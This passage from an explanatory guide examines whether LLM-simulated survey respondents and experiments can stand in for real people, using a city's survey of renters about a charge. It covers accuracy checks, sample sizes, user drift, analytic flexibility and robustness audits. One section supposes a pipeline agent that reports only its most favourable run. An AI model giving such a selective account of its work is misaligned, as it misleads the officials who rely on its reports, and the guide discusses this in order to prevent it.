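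The paper also works out how much passing the check can show about the effect of a change. If the treatment and control groups each only have to land between 36% and 63%, the difference between them can be anything from −27 to +27 points. A city that accepted ranges this wide for renters who had read the sentence about the buses and renters who hadn't would learn almost nothing about whether the sentence works. Narrowing the ranges reduces this uncertainty in proportion, so if each group is within 2 points of the human figure, the simulated effect is within 4 points of the real one. But even a perfect match on the average and the variance doesn't show which people hold which views.

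Nakajima's experiment was small, with one model and six games per persona in each version. It included no human players, and the human experiments Nakajima cites used different rules and payoffs. We can't use the experiment to estimate how often real simulations pass checks for bad reasons. But the arithmetic holds for any simulation, and Pew's abortion question shows the same problem in a survey.

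### Twins built from long interviews

Giving the model more information about each person helps. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, then built a simulated twin of each person from the transcript. Supporters of simulation often cite the study's original result, that the twins reproduced answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, with 85% accuracy.

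That doesn't mean that 85% of the answers were right. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, the figure is *normalised*, meaning that it compares the twin with the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the twin matches / share that the person repeats two weeks later

The adjustment is reasonable because people change their minds, misread questions and hesitate between options, and a twin can't be expected to predict that. But it also makes weak predictions look good. The revised version of the study, which uses Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5, gives the unadjusted figures. Dividing each by 79.5%, the participants' own consistency, gives the approximate normalised figure.

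| Source of the predicted answers | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin built from demographic traits | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin built from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everybody already scores 75%, so 87% is less impressive than it sounds. The interview twins closed half the gap between that rule and the participants' own consistency, and the twins with both sources closed two-thirds, which is a real improvement. The demographic twins, which are the same kind as the city's 1,000 personas, barely beat the rule.

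The table also shows how twins can predict individuals quite well and still produce a bad poll. If 60% of people would say yes to a question, a simulation that answers yes for everyone gets 60% of individuals right but reports 100% support. Park and colleagues therefore measured eight distortions, including wrong averages, too little variance and attitudes that match ideology too closely. Compared with demographic twins, the twins with both sources removed a median of 53.5% of these distortions. They were no better at predicting choices in games with real money, where the simulated players were still more rational than people.

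Training a model on other participants' answers to the questions being tested raised the match to 75.2%, but a city with those answers would already have its survey results. Interview twins have a similar drawback, because an interviewer who spends two hours with a renter could ask about the charge directly. The twins make more sense for an organisation that will have many later questions for the same people. Even then, it should keep checking the twins' answers against real ones, since Pew's twins had 71 earlier answers each and were still far off on Iran.

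### How many people to ask

Suppose the city questions 300 randomly chosen renters and true support is near 50%. The margin of error is then about 5.7 points, and the check exposes the simulation when the simulated figure falls outside that margin. The chance of this is roughly

chance of detection = Φ( error / *s* − 1.96 ), where *s* = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *s* is the standard error, which is 2.9 points for 300 people, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below the value in brackets. The table shows the result for Pew's average error, the average error of Verasight's best pipeline, and a small error of 3 points.

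| Renters questioned | Margin of error | 12-point error detected | 6.6-point error detected | 3-point error detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 67% | 26% | 9% |
| 300 | 5.7 points | over 98% | 63% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | nearly 100% | over 98% | 47% |
| 2,200 | 2.1 points | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 80% |

So a sample of 300 people is enough to catch a simulation as inaccurate as Pew's was on average, but it would miss a 3-point error more than four times out of five. The city therefore can't treat "no significant difference" as proof that the simulation is accurate. If 60% of the 300 favour the charge, the true share is probably between 54.5% and 65.5%, so the simulated 62% could be anywhere from 7.5 points too high to 3.5 points too low. The simulation passes if the city decided beforehand to accept errors of up to 10 points, but if its limit was 5 points, the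 sample is too small to show whether the simulation meets it.

Checking the simulation's answers for separate groups takes a larger sample. If half of the 300 own a car, the margin of error is 8 points for each half and about 11 for the gap between them. A sample of that size would reveal a 24-point gap that the simulation had missed, but it would often fail to detect a 10-point one. For a group that makes up a tenth of renters, the sample contains about 30 people and the margin is 18 points, so the city would have to recruit extra members of that group. It is much easier to detect that a simulation gives too few "not sure" answers. If the twins' 4% were correct, about 12 of the 300 would choose that option, while Pew's human rate implies 48.

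Each added comparison also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 95% level, a perfectly accurate simulation would fail at least one about 40% of the time. This is another reason to settle on a few quantities in advance.

These figures assume a random sample in which everyone replies. Refusals and weighting make the real margins of error wider. A cheap online panel may also include AI agents posing as people, in which case the city would be comparing its simulated answers with other AI-generated answers.

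The 300 real answers, 60% of them in favour, are enough for the city to tell the council that a majority of renters probably supports the charge. The simulated answers are still worth keeping if statistical calibration can use them to make the estimate from the real answers more precise.

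## Checking whether a simulated experiment measures a real effect

Asking 300 renters about the charge shows how far off the simulated level of support is. If the city also wants to know whether a message would change that level, it needs a separate check. When a simulation overstates support by 15 points both with and without the message, the errors cancel when the city subtracts one figure from the other, so the estimated effect is still correct. But if the simulation is 3 points too high with the message and 3 points too low without it, the estimated effect is 6 points too high, even though both support figures are close to the true ones.

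### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. In the original experiment, 59,508 participants in 62 countries received either no intervention or one of 11 climate interventions, such as a message about scientific consensus. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each answered as every participant. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and the number of trees a participant planted by working on a task, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

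The language models' predictions of individual people's scores were off by 24 to 26 points on average, only slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points for two ordinary regression models fitted to human data. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions.

Li and Ji also compared prompts by how accurately they simulated the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a city without experimental data would have to. The prompt that did best on this test showed the model six answers from similar people. It made the answers more realistic but increased the error in the estimated effect of the intervention in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of tree planting, that error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A prompt that had the model first reason about the person's values improved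 realism less consistently, but it reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations.

The errors arose partly because the models tied behaviour too closely to attitudes. The correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 among those GPT simulated. A city should therefore be especially wary of a simulation that predicts how many drivers a message will persuade to take the bus. Two smaller climate experiments also showed no consistent link between realistic answers and accurate estimates of effects. All three models were cheap and are now old, so current models may make errors of a different size.

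### One persona, two different people

The two groups in a simulated experiment can differ in more than the treatment even when the same persona sees both versions, a design that seems to match the groups more closely than random assignment does. A persona of a few lines leaves almost everything about a person open, and the model fills the gaps using the whole prompt, including the treatment text. The treatment can therefore lead the model to imitate a different kind of person in each group, which is called user drift.

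In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) showed GPT-4o-mini 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the normal level and had it fill in details that the experiment had left open. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product. Raising today's price can't change what a real shopper paid last time. The model was reproducing a pattern from ordinary shopping, where these prices are often high at the same time.

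This matters because a high price deters buyers less when everything else is expensive too. When Gui and Toubia asked 991 Americans the same purchase question, fewer wanted a product as its price rose. GPT's simulated demand first rose with the price and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give a formal account of the problem. Let *L* be the traits stated in the persona, *X* the full set of a person's traits, *a* the treatment and *Y* the answer. In a real trial, the average answer under treatment *a* is

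sum over all possible *X* of (average *Y* for a person *X* under *a*) × P(*X* | *L*)

In a simulated trial it is

sum over all possible *X* of (average *Y* for a person *X* under *a*) × P(*X* | *a*, *L*)

The first factor describes how each kind of person responds, and the second gives the mix of people. In a real trial the treatment can't affect the mix, because people have their traits before anyone shows them a message. A model reads the persona and the treatment before it generates an answer, so the kind of person it imitates can depend on both. Lin and colleagues conclude that a simulated experiment resembles an *observational study*, which compares people who happened to encounter different things, such as those who chose to read a leaflet and those who didn't. The result then needs a correction:

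true effect = observed effect − selection bias

Here *selection bias* is the difference in answers that comes only from the different mix of people.

### A false effect of 7.5 points

Suppose the city tests a sentence saying that the charge would speed up business deliveries, and the sentence changes nobody's mind. Support for the charge is 80% among Democrats and 30% among Republicans. The personas come from census tables and don't state a party, so the model treats the sentence as a hint that the reader cares about business and imitates Republicans more often.

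| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 60% | 45% |
| Republicans | 40% | 55% |
| Overall support | 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 30 = 60% | 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 30 = 52.5% |

The simulation shows an effect of −7.5 points, which is entirely selection bias, and the city concludes that the sentence backfires. The size of the false effect is the change in the Republican share (15 points) times the gap in support between the parties (50 points).

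Drift can also hide a real effect. If the sentence raised support by 7.5 points in both parties, the simulation would show 60% support both with and without it, and the city would drop a message that works.

### Detecting drift and reducing it

Lin and colleagues borrow a test from epidemiology that uses a *negative control outcome*, a trait that the treatment cannot change. If this trait differs between the two groups, the groups contain different people. The procedure for the city would be as follows.

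1. Choose negative control outcomes that are related to views on the charge, such as party, or whether the renter owned a car last year.
2. Show each persona both versions, and ask the control questions in separate conversations from the main question, so that one answer can't influence another.
3. Measure the *total variation distance* between the groups, which is half the sum of the differences in the share giving each answer. In the example it is ½ × (|0.45 − 0.60| + |0.55 − 0.40|) = 0.15. Identical groups score 0 and groups with no answers in common score 1.
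4. If the distance exceeds a limit set in advance, add a few traits that bear on the message and the charge to each persona, with the same values in both groups.
5. Run the experiment again with the longer personas, and repeat until the distance is below the limit.

For the fourth step, Lin and colleagues pick values at random from the model's answers in the two groups combined. In the example, this makes 47.5% of the personas Republican in both groups. Support is then 56.25% with and without the sentence, so the false effect disappears. But 47.5% is only the average of two estimates from the model, so a city that has voter registration figures for its renters should use those instead.

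Lin and colleagues tried the procedure on six models: two versions of Qwen3, two Gemma models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 3 Flash. In a survey setting, the simulated person read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then rated the priority of reducing illegal immigration. In two other settings, the person discussed a book or a film with a recommendation agent instructed to be positive or negative about it. For most models, the researchers ran 100 personas 30 times each.

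Before any correction, the control traits differed substantially between the groups for most models, but GPT-OSS-20B and the small Gemma model drifted very little when the topic was films. Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from a few hints. If so, the city can't solve the problem by buying a stronger model.

Adding detail to the personas did not always help. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the distance for several models. Adding religion tended to reduce it, and it fell further once the personas included targeted answers, such as whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. The estimated effects also changed over the first few rounds and then settled.

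Correcting for only some of the differences between groups can make a comparison worse. Suppose the sentence about deliveries makes the model imitate more Republicans, which lowers support by 7.5 points, and more people without a car, which raises it by 7.5. The two biases cancel. If the city adds car ownership to the personas but not party, it removes only the second bias, and the estimate becomes 7.5 points too low. Lin and colleagues don't establish whether this happened in their survey. Their result is still a warning for the city, because its personas consist almost entirely of generic census traits.

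### Where the remedy fails

The test works only if the control traits are well chosen. If the city asks simulated renters whether they are left-handed, it will probably find the same share in both groups and learn nothing about whether the groups differ by party. A control is also a poor choice if the treatment could affect it in real people. Some controls in the immigration survey were other political priorities, such as dealing with terrorism. A statement about border security could plausibly change what a real person says about terrorism, so a difference on that question is weak evidence of drift.

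Chance alone also produces some distance. With 30 answers per group and a trait that splits evenly, two identical groups will differ by about 0.10 on average. The city can estimate this baseline by running the version without the sentence twice and comparing the two runs.

Adding traits may not work, even with a good test. For GPT-OSS-20B, the distance mostly stayed flat in the book and film settings, and in some settings the model often refused to answer the control questions. Longer personas can make the two groups more alike but also change the overall population. Gui and Toubia point out that mentioning a trait draws the model's attention to it. A simulated shopper whose prompt includes a competing product's price will probably take it into account, even though a real shopper may never look at it.

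Gui and Toubia therefore recommend revealing the experiment's design to the model. If the prompt explains that researchers are varying the price, the model should be less likely to treat a high price as a sign of an expensive shop. This improved the results for every model they tested. Researchers usually hide the design from human participants because people who know it may give the answers they think the researchers want. A model's answers might be biased in the same way, so this remedy also needs to be checked against human data.

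Lin and colleagues did not compare their corrected effects with effects measured in people, so their results don't show whether removing drift brings a simulated effect closer to the real one.

### Effects that people don't show

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) provide the broadest comparison of simulated and human experiments. They simulated 156 experiments from 50 journal articles, each with as many participants as the original study. Each model call contained only one version of the materials. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

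| Model | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced | Main effects significant in the simulation but not in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 45.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.6% | 61.7% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.2% | 62.9% | 82.8% |

An *interaction* is a difference in effect between groups or conditions. For example, the sentence about buses might persuade renters without a car more than it persuades car owners. The last column gives a share of the effects that were not significant in people, and some of those effects may still be real.

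Cui and colleagues suggest that models may pick up subtle effects because they don't get tired or distracted, but their own breakdown makes this hard to accept as the main reason. Compared with people, GPT-4's answers varied 45% less within each group, as one would expect from attentive participants, but the difference between the groups was also 147% larger. For inattention to explain that larger difference, about 60% of the human participants would have to have ignored the treatment completely. If both changes applied to one experiment, a human difference of one standard error, which is far from significant, would become about 4.5 standard errors. User drift could explain some of the larger differences, since the models never received both versions together, but Cui and colleagues didn't measure it.

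GPT-4 did much worse on sensitive topics. It reproduced 41.5% of main effects involving race, compared with 76.8% of the others, and 57.8% of those involving gender, compared with 74.3% of the others. A city that used it to study whether landlords treat Black and white applicants differently could easily miss real discrimination. Claude showed no significant drop on either topic, and DeepSeek's drops fell just short of significance. Cui and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that discourages controversial answers. Lin and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers hardly changed in response to the statements about border security, though they ran only ten personas on that model.

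Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested a more recent model on a single experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of them, each headline also carried a label with an AI system's verdict. Hoq and Weninger turned every human rating into a prompt and applied the same statistical analysis to the simulated ratings.

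| Source of ratings | Variation explained by the label | Gap between headlines favouring one's own side and the other side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% | about 0 |

The label had a statistically significant effect in all three models, so a check on significance alone would have passed Llama, whose ratings depended more than 50 times as much on the label as people's did. The prompts stated each participant's political affiliation, which should have limited drift in the trait that matters most for this task. GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on both measures, but the human effect of the label was so small that a model whose ratings didn't depend on the label would also have come close to it.

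### What a matched effect establishes

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, turn this point into a general test. Researchers often decide that a simulated effect matches a human one if

|simulated effect − human effect| + 1.645 × (standard error of that difference) < accepted margin

Someone who always predicts an effect of exactly zero, without running any simulation, passes the same check whenever

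|human effect| + 1.645 × (standard error of the human effect) < accepted margin

The second formula can be calculated before the simulation starts. Suppose the city tests the sentence about buses on two groups of 500 real renters and accepts a margin of 8 points. The standard error of the effect is about 3.1 points, and 1.645 times that is 5.1. If the human effect is 2 points, a prediction of zero scores 7.1 and passes, so passing doesn't show that a simulation reacts to the sentence at all. If the human effect is 7 points, a prediction of zero scores 12.1 and fails. The simulated effect must then be within about 2.9 points of 7, so passing is a real test. With a margin of 5 points, no separate simulation could pass, however accurate, because the human estimate is too imprecise.

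Shao and colleagues applied this to the published data behind GPT-4's high correlation with 70 survey experiments. They examined 156 effects that the original researchers had predicted, using a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, or about 10 points on a yes-or-no question with opinion fairly evenly divided. GPT-4 matched 58 of the effects, but always predicting zero would have matched 72, including 42 of the same ones. The other 16 matches are better evidence for the model, because random noise would be expected to match fewer than two of the effects that a prediction of zero misses. So GPT-4 did react to the treatments, but the number of matches is a poor measure of how well it predicted their effects.

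The same check applies to newer models. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants in two experiments about climate norms. One experiment, with 4,003 Americans, tested the effect of telling people that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. This had practically no effect on their intentions to speak out (0.007 standard deviations). Sonnet's effect of 0.028 was within the 0.10 margin of the human result, as were the slightly negative effects from a Qwen and a Gemma model. A prediction of zero would have passed all four planned comparisons on intentions across the two experiments, while Sonnet passed three.

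The information did change what people believed about other Americans, by 0.351 standard deviations. The beliefs of Sonnet's simulated people changed by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. Sonnet got the right result for intentions but missed most of the change in beliefs. Shao and colleagues decided to emphasise this comparison only after seeing the data, but the gap is far larger than chance would explain. The gap also shows that a simulation can underestimate an effect as well as exaggerate one.

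In a second study, Shao and colleagues simulated five-person discussions in which each member knows different facts. An AI facilitator led real groups to mention 2.9 more of the 30 facts. Groups simulated with Sonnet mentioned 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so they could gain at most 2.76, less than the human effect. With the facilitator, they gained 1.02, while groups simulated with a Mistral model mentioned 1.79 fewer.

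Shao and colleagues recommend adding a control that a simulation can pass only by reacting to the treatment. For the sentence about buses, the city could ask both groups where the revenue from the charge would go. Real renters who have read the sentence should mention buses more often, and the city can measure by how much. If the simulated renters don't show a similar change, a match on support for the charge is very little evidence of whether the sentence works.

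## Re-running the pipeline and reading its trace

A comparison with real renters tests only the simulation that the pipeline ran. The same request could have led to hundreds of other reasonable simulations, some of which would have given the council a different answer. The city therefore needs to know how much its 62% depends on choices that nobody at the city made.

### Choices the pipeline makes without asking

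To find out whether renters support the $9 charge, the pipeline has to settle at least eight things.

| Choice | What the pipeline might do | How this can change the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use whichever model is the default | Pew's two models were 30 points apart on one question |
| Prompt wording | Mention the price before the better buses | The agents react to whatever the text stresses |
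| Persona fields | Include age, income and district but no car | The model guesses who drives |
| Memory | Show each agent only the last two rounds | Agents forget early arguments |
| Who talks to whom | Link each renter to similar neighbours | Agents mostly hear their own view |
| Number of rounds | Stop after five | Support may still be rising or falling |
| Exclusions | Drop everyone who is "not sure" | If 10% are unsure, 62% of the rest is only 56% of all renters |
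| Statistical specification | Adjust for income when comparing car owners with others | The gap between the two groups may shrink or vanish |

With two options for each of the eight choices, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible simulations. Researchers call this freedom *analytic flexibility*. Human studies have it too, since the same answers can be analyzed in many ways. But a pollster who dislikes the answers of 1,000 renters has to pay to collect new ones, while a researcher running a pipeline can replace every simulated respondent in minutes.

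### How much the choices matter

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured the effect of four such choices: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the demographic details in the persona, and whether the model answered the questions together or separately. Combining these choices gave 252 set-ups, each of which simulated the same 85 people, who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans.

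The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but among the simulated ones it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 depending on the set-up, so a researcher could have reported a strong link, no link or a reversed one. One GPT-3.5 set-up gave 0.24, almost exactly the human figure. Lowering its *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks words, from 1 to 0.5 gave 0.00, and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18. The set-ups with a temperature of zero covered the same range, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the whole spread.

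The human figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into two halves, the correlations in each half typically differed by 0.24. The simulations' typical error was only slightly larger, at 0.26. The average set-up was thus about as accurate as a very small human sample, but a researcher who runs only one set-up can't tell whether its accuracy is close to that average.

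A second test, with 500 people, revisited the best-known study in the field. Argyle and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 reproduced how strongly Americans' political and demographic answers correlate. Their simulated pattern correlated with the human one at 0.72. Across the 53 of 66 variants that Cummins could analyse, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

No set-up was best in both tests. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full personal details did best in the second test but worse than about three-quarters of the set-ups in the first. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

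### From several tries to one reported result

This flexibility can lead an agent to a misleading result without any intent to deceive. Suppose its first run puts support for the charge at 44%. The agent treats that as unexpected, looks for a fault, finds that the personas don't mention bus routes, adds them and gets 62%. That looks plausible, so it stops. Each step is defensible, but the agent looked for faults only when the result was unexpected, and the report describes the last set-up as if it were the only one.

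The size of the distortion is easy to estimate. If simulated support averages 50% across 12 reasonable set-ups, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the highest of the 12 will on average be about

50 + 1.63 × 8 = 63%

where 1.63 is the expected maximum of 12 draws from a standard normal distribution. An agent that reports the most favourable set-up thus finds a clear majority where the typical result is an even split.

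Selection can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Cummins picked the set-up that best matched one half of the 85 people. In that half, it gave a correlation of 0.169, close to the people's 0.165. In the other half, it gave −0.02, while the people's correlation was 0.357. With the 500 people of the second test, the chosen set-up's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. So the city can use real answers to choose a set-up if it has enough of them and tests the choice on people it hasn't used yet.

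Cummins ran every set-up and published them all, so the results show how much room an agent has to select among them, but not how often agents do so.

### How small changes grow when agents interact

Analytic flexibility can do more damage in a multi-agent simulation, because one agent's answer becomes part of another agent's prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or exploits the other. Every prompt described the agent as a strategic player trying to maximise its payoff. The researchers changed only whether this description was a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

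When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format doesn't matter. Changing how the agents saw the game's history had little effect.

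A reader could easily miss that the game's software recorded a refusal to cooperate whenever it couldn't read an agent's reply after one retry. This keeps every run complete, but any format that produced more garbled replies would also make the players look more selfish.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), published by the same team in October, measures how much of the shift comes from interaction. Against opponents that followed fixed rules, changing the format from paragraph to bullet list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the same change shifted cooperation by 75 points, from 98% to 23%. Interaction also enlarged the shift for Claude and Gemini but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek. Some of the increase may simply come from both players getting the new format in the games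 between two agents.

A small calculation shows how interaction can do this. Suppose that renters in a simulation influence one another, and that support in each round is

12 + 0.8 × (support in the previous round)

Support that starts at 60% stays there, because 12 + 0.8 × 60 = 60. Now a slightly different wording lowers the 12 to 10. Support falls to 58% after one round, 56.4% after two and 50.3% after sixteen. In the long run, the shift is

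shift in one round / (1 − influence) = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points

If the agents tended to react against one another, with an influence of −0.5, the same 2 points would shrink to 1.3. The city can't know which will happen until it runs the simulation, and the result may differ between models.

Rules unrelated to the agents' characters can matter as much as the characters do. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* lists three that developers often leave implicit: who sees what, who acts when, and what everybody knows at the start. If the simulated renters answer in turn and can read earlier answers, the first one in the file may influence the rest, which can't happen if they all answer at once. And if every prompt mentions that low-income drivers are exempt, every simulated renter knows about the exemption, but a real city couldn't count on all its renters having heard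 of it.

That paper makes the argument without experiments, but Ye and colleagues tested some of these rules. They simulated 100 social media users with fixed opinions on AI regulation, each of whom saw only posts by direct contacts. In the network where contacts were least alike, 46% of interactions were between users on the same side. When contacts were modestly more alike, the share rose to 54%, so whether users mostly engaged with their own side depended on how the researchers set up the network. Showing each user ten posts instead of five raised the share further, to 57%.

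Even the results of such tests can change. In the May paper, GPT-5.2's results depended on the number of posts but not significantly on how often users became active. In the October paper, Ye and colleagues found the reverse. Unlike the May paper, the October paper matched runs by their random starting points and corrected for the number of comparisons, which may explain part of the difference.

### Running a robustness audit

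A *robustness audit* re-runs a simulation with defensible changes to its set-up to see whether the finding holds. The procedure below combines the reporting card that Ye and colleagues propose with Cummins's advice.

1. **Fix the claim.** For the city, this is "more than half of simulated renters favour the charge". It fails in any variant that comes out at 50% or less.
2. **List the defensible variants.** Separate changes to the situation, such as whether renters discuss the charge, from changes to its presentation, such as a paragraph or a list. If the finding depends on the situation, the city can limit its claim to that situation. If it depends on the presentation, it is probably a product of the software.
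3. **Commit to the list.** Record the variants, the models and the number of runs before looking at any results.
4. **Run all of them.** Keep every result, and count the refusals and unreadable replies.
5. **Report the whole range.** Then label the claim *robust*, *scope-limited* (it holds under stated conditions), *implementation-sensitive* or *inconclusive*.

This invented audit covers two models, two persona formats and three versions of the survey. The original 62% is in the top left corner. The figures in the last column are averages over 30 runs, because 1,000 agents that influence one another don't give 1,000 independent answers.

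| Model and persona format | Buses mentioned first | Price mentioned first | Buses first, after five rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, paragraph | 62% | 55% | 71% |
| Model A, list | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| Model B, paragraph | 54% | **47%** | **49%** |
| Model B, list | 52% | **44%** | **41%** |

The majority disappears in four of the twelve cells. An auditor who changed one thing at a time would have missed this, because each single change from the starting 62% still gives a majority: 58% with a different format, 55% with a different wording, 71% with discussion and 54% with a different model. Support falls below half only when model B is combined with another change. Varying one component at a time, which *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* recommends, is a good way to find out what each component does, but it can't establish that a finding holds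 when several components change together.

The claim depends on the implementation, because switching from model A to model B reverses the majority in four of the six possible comparisons. The brief should therefore report that simulated support ranged from 41% to 71% and exceeded 50% in eight of twelve set-ups. An average of the twelve would hide the disagreement. The effect of the wording is less of a problem, since real renters may also answer differently when they hear the price first.

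With 1,000 personas, the cells at 51%, 52% and 47% are within the margin of error of an even split, and running more personas would show which side of 50% each falls on. The 44% is clearly below half.

Ye and colleagues anticipate the objection that audits cost too much. They suggest testing the choices most likely to affect the claim, using several models before generalising, and holding a hypothesis to a lower standard than policy advice. Auditing a short survey costs little anyway. One of Argyle's simulated experiments cost $29, so twelve runs would cost about $350.

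A more serious limitation is that a robust finding can still be wrong, so an audit can justify removing the 62% from the brief but can't justify including it. If every model has learned the same mistaken idea of renters, all twelve cells will agree and the finding will pass the audit. The range is also not a confidence interval for real opinion, and an auditor can narrow it by choosing nearly identical variants.

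### What a trace can show

The *trace* is the stored record of every prompt, message, tool call and intermediate result in a run. It is the best protection against selective reporting if it also covers abandoned runs. If the trace contains eleven earlier versions of the survey, the reader can see that the 62% came from the twelfth.

A trace can also reveal faults that don't show up in the results. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tries out RePair, a method for testing explanations in simulations, on a simulated housing block that white and Black households could move away from. The traces showed that some households had decided to move but the software had never moved them. The researchers fixed this, added an automatic check and repeated the affected runs. They also found that decisions to move occurred in only one of six test runs when households could pick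 as many actions as they liked, but in all six when households had to pick a single action.

A simulation with 1,000 agents and 16 rounds produces 16,000 replies, too many for anyone to read in full. The city could have software check that every persona keeps the same car and income throughout, that every answer is one of the permitted options, and that the number of prompts equals the number of answers plus the recorded exclusions. A person can then read a random sample and the runs that gave the most extreme results.

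The order of events in a trace can rule out an explanation. In another RePair simulation, agents were supposed to become more generous by copying generous partners. Some effects appeared in the first round, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so copying can't have caused them. But the order of events can't confirm an explanation, because generosity that rose only after agents saw their partners' choices could still come from recall.

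### Testing explanations instead of reading them

Many simulations ask each agent for a reason along with its answer. These reasons are easy to quote in a brief, but a model generates them in the same way as the rest of its text, and they may not reflect what produced the answer. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell by 75 points when its persona was reformatted as a bullet list. Ye and colleagues had their agents give a brief reason for every move, but probably none of those reasons mentioned the formatting.

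As with the recycling boxes, removing the supposed cause is more informative. If simulated renters say they favour the charge because of cleaner air, but support stays at 62% when the prompt no longer mentions cleaner air, that part of the prompt wasn't needed for the result.

RePair does this systematically. The researchers write a proposed mechanism as one sentence, add it to every agent's description, and compare the result with a run that is identical except for that sentence. They repeat the comparison with different models and wordings, then calculate

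control power = average effect / standard deviation of the effect across set-ups

which rewards effects that are consistent as well as large. On the simulated block, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left in each half-year, a gap of 2.4 points. A sentence about not wanting to live mostly among people unlike oneself widened the gap to 6.0 points. A sentence expressing prejudice against other groups widened it further, to 6.8, but less consistently, so its control power was lower (1.09 compared with 1.30).

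The traces then show whether the mechanism operated. Some households were given a sentence saying that getting to know new neighbours improved their opinion of them. The sentence had no clear effect on the gap, but this result didn't test the theory that contact reduces prejudice, because the simulation never produced the extra contact. Households given the sentence directed only 34% of their actions at neighbours, compared with 43% without it.

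This is much better evidence than an agent's own account, but it has weaknesses. An agent that is told to dislike being in a minority and then moves away may simply be following its prompt, which is one of the three mechanisms that can produce the same simulated result. Wording can also change the result, as in a game about contributing to a common fund, where contributions rose or fell depending on how a dislike of unequal payoffs was phrased.

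Whether the agents' reasons resemble people's is a separate question. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 Indian women to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and to explain why. Language models sorted the written reasons into seven types, such as price and trust in the product's claims, and marked each as favouring or blocking a purchase. Adding these reasons to a statistical model that already used the women's traits and the product descriptions reduced its average error in predicting the ratings from 0.86 to 0.63 points.

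The researchers then had a language model guess each woman's reasons from her profile and the product description. For 30 deliberately difficult cases, they put different sets of reasons into the same statistical model.

| Reasons used | Average error in predicted purchase intent |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 points |
| None | 1.76 points |
| Other women's, shuffled at random | 1.85 points |
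| Guessed by the language model | 2.28 points |

The guessed reasons were worse than none. The model tended to repeat the selling points in the product description, including ones that had put the woman off. For example, one participant doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, while a simulated version of her might list the natural ingredients as an attraction. Thirty hard cases from one small study can't show how common this is, and the women wrote their reasons after giving their ratings, so their reasons may also be partly rationalisations. But a city that had simulated renters explain their objections to the charge could easily get back the points in its own leaflet, and learn nothing about why real renters would vote against it.

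## Combining simulated answers with a human sample

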